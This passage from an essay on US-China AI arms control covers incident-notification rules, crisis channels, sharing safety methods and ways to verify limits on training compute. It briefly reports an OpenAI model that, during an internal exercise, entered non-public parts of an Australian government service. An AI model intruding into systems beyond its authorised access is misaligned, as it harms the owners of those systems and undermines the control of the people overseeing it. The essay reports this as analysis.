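It is harder to say when an AI incident is serious enough to require notice. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries share neither criteria for giving notice nor an understanding of how to respond. Nuclear diplomats faced the same problem after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not admit until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report an accident if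 its radioactive release could matter for another country's safety. That wording left room for judgement but was much better than having no rule.

A similar rule for AI could require notice whenever an agent enters computers in the other country without permission. Such an intrusion has already occurred between allies. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The agent crossed a border more clearly in this case than in the attack on Hugging Face, but the new channel would not have covered the case because the channel connects only Washington and Beijing.

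A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI agent can spread through a network in hours, so a channel that either side ignores during a dispute would fail when it was most needed.

Joint testing requires more openness. American and Chinese institutes could begin by running agreed tests on an open model, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3, and comparing the results. That way, neither country would expose a secret model. They would probably keep their best hacking tests to themselves, because a test built around an unknown software flaw could also be used in an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

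Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Americans a good reason to attend, but Chinese officials could expect the same benefit, so each side will be careful about what it reveals.

### Sharing safety without sharing weapons

The nuclear powers had to decide how much to help a rival with safety. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety and security methods with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan.

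The electronic locks for nuclear weapons that American officials described publicly in 1962 were an easy case for sharing safety technology with a rival. A speech was enough to explain the basic idea, that a weapon should not work without a code. Soviet engineers could design their own version without seeing an American warhead, and the locks made Soviet weapons harder to misuse without making them more destructive.

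Ding argues that complicated methods are harder to transfer, because much of the knowledge is practical and people learn it by working together. After the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories spent years visiting each other's sites and improving the protection of plutonium and uranium. Personal trust between them made this possible. American laboratories began similar exchanges with China in the mid-1990s, but these ended within a few years amid accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

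The recipient may also be suspicious. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch that could disable the weapons.

Some AI safety methods, like the basic idea of the locks, can be shared without revealing much. One laboratory can advise another to keep agents off the internet during a hacking test, or to check a model for dangerous skills before release, without saying how it trains its own models. Other methods are more like the later laboratory work. A classifier that blocks requests for cyberattacks learns from examples of attacks, so sharing its training data would mean sharing those examples. A Chinese developer might also be reluctant to install a finished American classifier, fearing a backdoor like those Chinese officials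 suspected in Nvidia's chips. Published designs that each side can build for itself avoid that problem.

AI also poses a difficulty that the locks did not, because a method for making a model safer can also make it more useful. In 2017, partly as work on safety, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI by asking people which behaviour they preferred. The method later helped to turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues consider both this problem and the danger of leaking secrets. They conclude that shared procedures and research on verification may be suitable areas for cooperation. Verification is particularly suitable because neither country will rely on monitoring equipment that the other designed alone.

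### Checking a limit on training

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without permission. That is about 33 times what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. A developer running Nvidia H200 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about 8,000 of them to reach the limit in six months, so inspectors would have to find any hidden group of chips that size.

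The rivals would start by counting chips. Few factories make advanced AI chips, and each chip can carry its own identity number. Both governments could keep a register of where every chip is and who owns it, much as they do for cars. China would have to let inspectors count the chips that leave its own factories. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing something similar in 1988, when American inspectors went to live outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah, to check what left each plant.

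A register of new chips would miss the old ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that 750,000 to a million restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, and about 1 per cent of them would be enough for the forbidden training run. Chinese companies might declare these chips if promised an amnesty, but some would have good reason not to reveal their suppliers. The problem would shrink over several years as the old chips failed or became too slow to be worth running.

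The next step is to inspect data centres. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips draws 150 to 200 megawatts, and satellites can detect its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A cluster of 8,000 draws only 12 to 16 megawatts, no more than many factories. Efficiency gains would make such clusters harder to find every year. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of 2.8 a year, about 1,000 chips could do the work of those 8,000 after two years.

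Inspectors could check a site that its owner has declared by picking identity numbers from the register at random and asking to see those chips, instead of looking at every chip. If 2 per cent of the chips were missing, a sample of 150 would include at least one missing chip 95 per cent of the time, because the chance that all 150 are present is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. The size of the site hardly affects this.

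Timing a chip's replies to a trusted computer could also show roughly where the chip is. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip replies within five milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometres from the computer, since the signal has to go there and back. This would show that a chip registered in Virginia had not moved to China, but not which building it was in.

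Undeclared sites are the greatest danger. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a complex they were inspecting.

Finally, inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an earlier language model. It works roughly like this:

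1. While a model trains, each chip occasionally stores a short code calculated from the weights it holds at that moment. The developer cannot change the code afterwards.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data, the program and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors take codes from some of the chips and check that they match the record.
4. They repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether each saved copy really leads to the next.
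5. They add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. A large unexplained difference suggests hidden training.

Inspectors could afford to repeat a random 1 per cent of the training, because doing so would cost only about 1 per cent as much as the original run.

But today's chips do not store such codes securely enough to stop a determined government from altering them, and nobody has tested the whole method against an opponent with a state's resources. Training has also become harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and then learns from the successful ones. Producing those answers involves almost the same work for the chips as serving customers, so a cheat could report it as ordinary use.

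### Inspection without giving away secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes a country to attack. Often no level of inspection satisfies both conditions. The problem is severe for AI, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have what the other side wanted to protect.

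One solution is to repeat the training on a sealed computer at the developer's site. Both countries would inspect the machine beforehand, and it would give the inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. American and Russian scientists worked on similar devices for nuclear warheads in the 1990s, but no treaty has used them to check warheads. Each side feared that the other could tamper with the equipment, and engineers would have to address the same fear here.

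Mauricio Baker and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent ways to check AI development, including features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and arrangements for staff to report violations. If three methods each had an independent 40 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78 per cent. In practice the methods could fail together, especially if a government controlled both the site and the staff. A Chinese engineer, for example, would take a grave risk by reporting a secret state project to foreigners.

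### An agency and a chip treaty

Haydn Belfield proposed two institutions that would work together in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025). The first, an International AI Agency, is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. National regulators would supervise their own developers, and the agency would check that the regulators supervised them properly. The second, a Secure Chips Agreement, is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which promises countries peaceful nuclear technology if they accept inspection and give up nuclear weapons. Under the agreement, only countries with a certified regulator could import advanced AI chips.

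The agency could find violations, and the chip agreement would give countries a reason to avoid them. Finding violations was not enough to stop North Korea. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration, but it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any punishment. Under a chip agreement, exporters could stop deliveries without a vote. The country could still use the chips it already had, but it would soon fall behind without new ones.

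The Secure Chips Agreement would put the most pressure on countries that make no advanced chips. It would put less on China, and less every year as Huawei and other Chinese companies improve. If China stayed outside, it could also sell its own chips to countries that failed certification. But the agreement would benefit China now by replacing a ban on the best American chips with a right to buy them. The United States would have to give up that ban in return for inspections. American officials who want the longest possible lead would refuse, but those who mainly fear secret or careless projects might accept.

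Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted a much stricter treaty in late 2025. It would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, a third of what Kimi K2 took, and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which could sit in a cupboard. Limits this strict are a sensible response to efficiency gains, but enforcing them would require far more intrusive searches than enforcing a limit that applied only to giant data centres.

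### Would China cheat?

Sceptics argue that an agreement would constrain the United States but not China. Shareholders, journalists and courts watch American companies, and an employee who disclosed a secret training run would attract wide attention. China has few such checks. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Bessent's position fits this view. AsiaOne reports that he wants American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, though he treats human control of military operations as separate from that competition.

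The history of the 2015 promise is a good argument against relying on promises, but a weaker one against inspections, because that agreement had none. The difference in openness may even give the United States a reason to want inspections. China can already learn a lot about American AI from newspapers, court cases and company filings, so the United States would learn more from an exchange of inspectors than China would.

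Inspectors don't need to catch every cheat, either. In the earlier example of two states, each racer adds 10 points of risk. Each state gets 0 if both hold back and −20 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 5. Suppose one state cheats, and the other has a probability p of finding out and then races too. Cheating is worthwhile only if 5(1 − p) is greater than 20p, or when p is below 20 per cent, so inspectors who caught one secret project in four would be enough to deter it.

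That result depends heavily on the size of the advantage from racing alone. If it is worth 100 points instead of 15, a successful cheat gets 90, and inspectors have to catch more than 82 per cent of secret projects to deter cheating. The victim must also find out in time to respond. If a forbidden training run takes six months, a yearly inspection is almost useless. A government will therefore want better verification than anyone can offer today if it expects the first superintelligence to decide everything, but could accept much less if it expects a slower contest.

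China also has reasons for doubt. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the next president would keep a bargain about AI. Delivering chips in stages, as inspections took place, would help with both countries' doubts, because neither would have to hand over much before seeing what the other had done.
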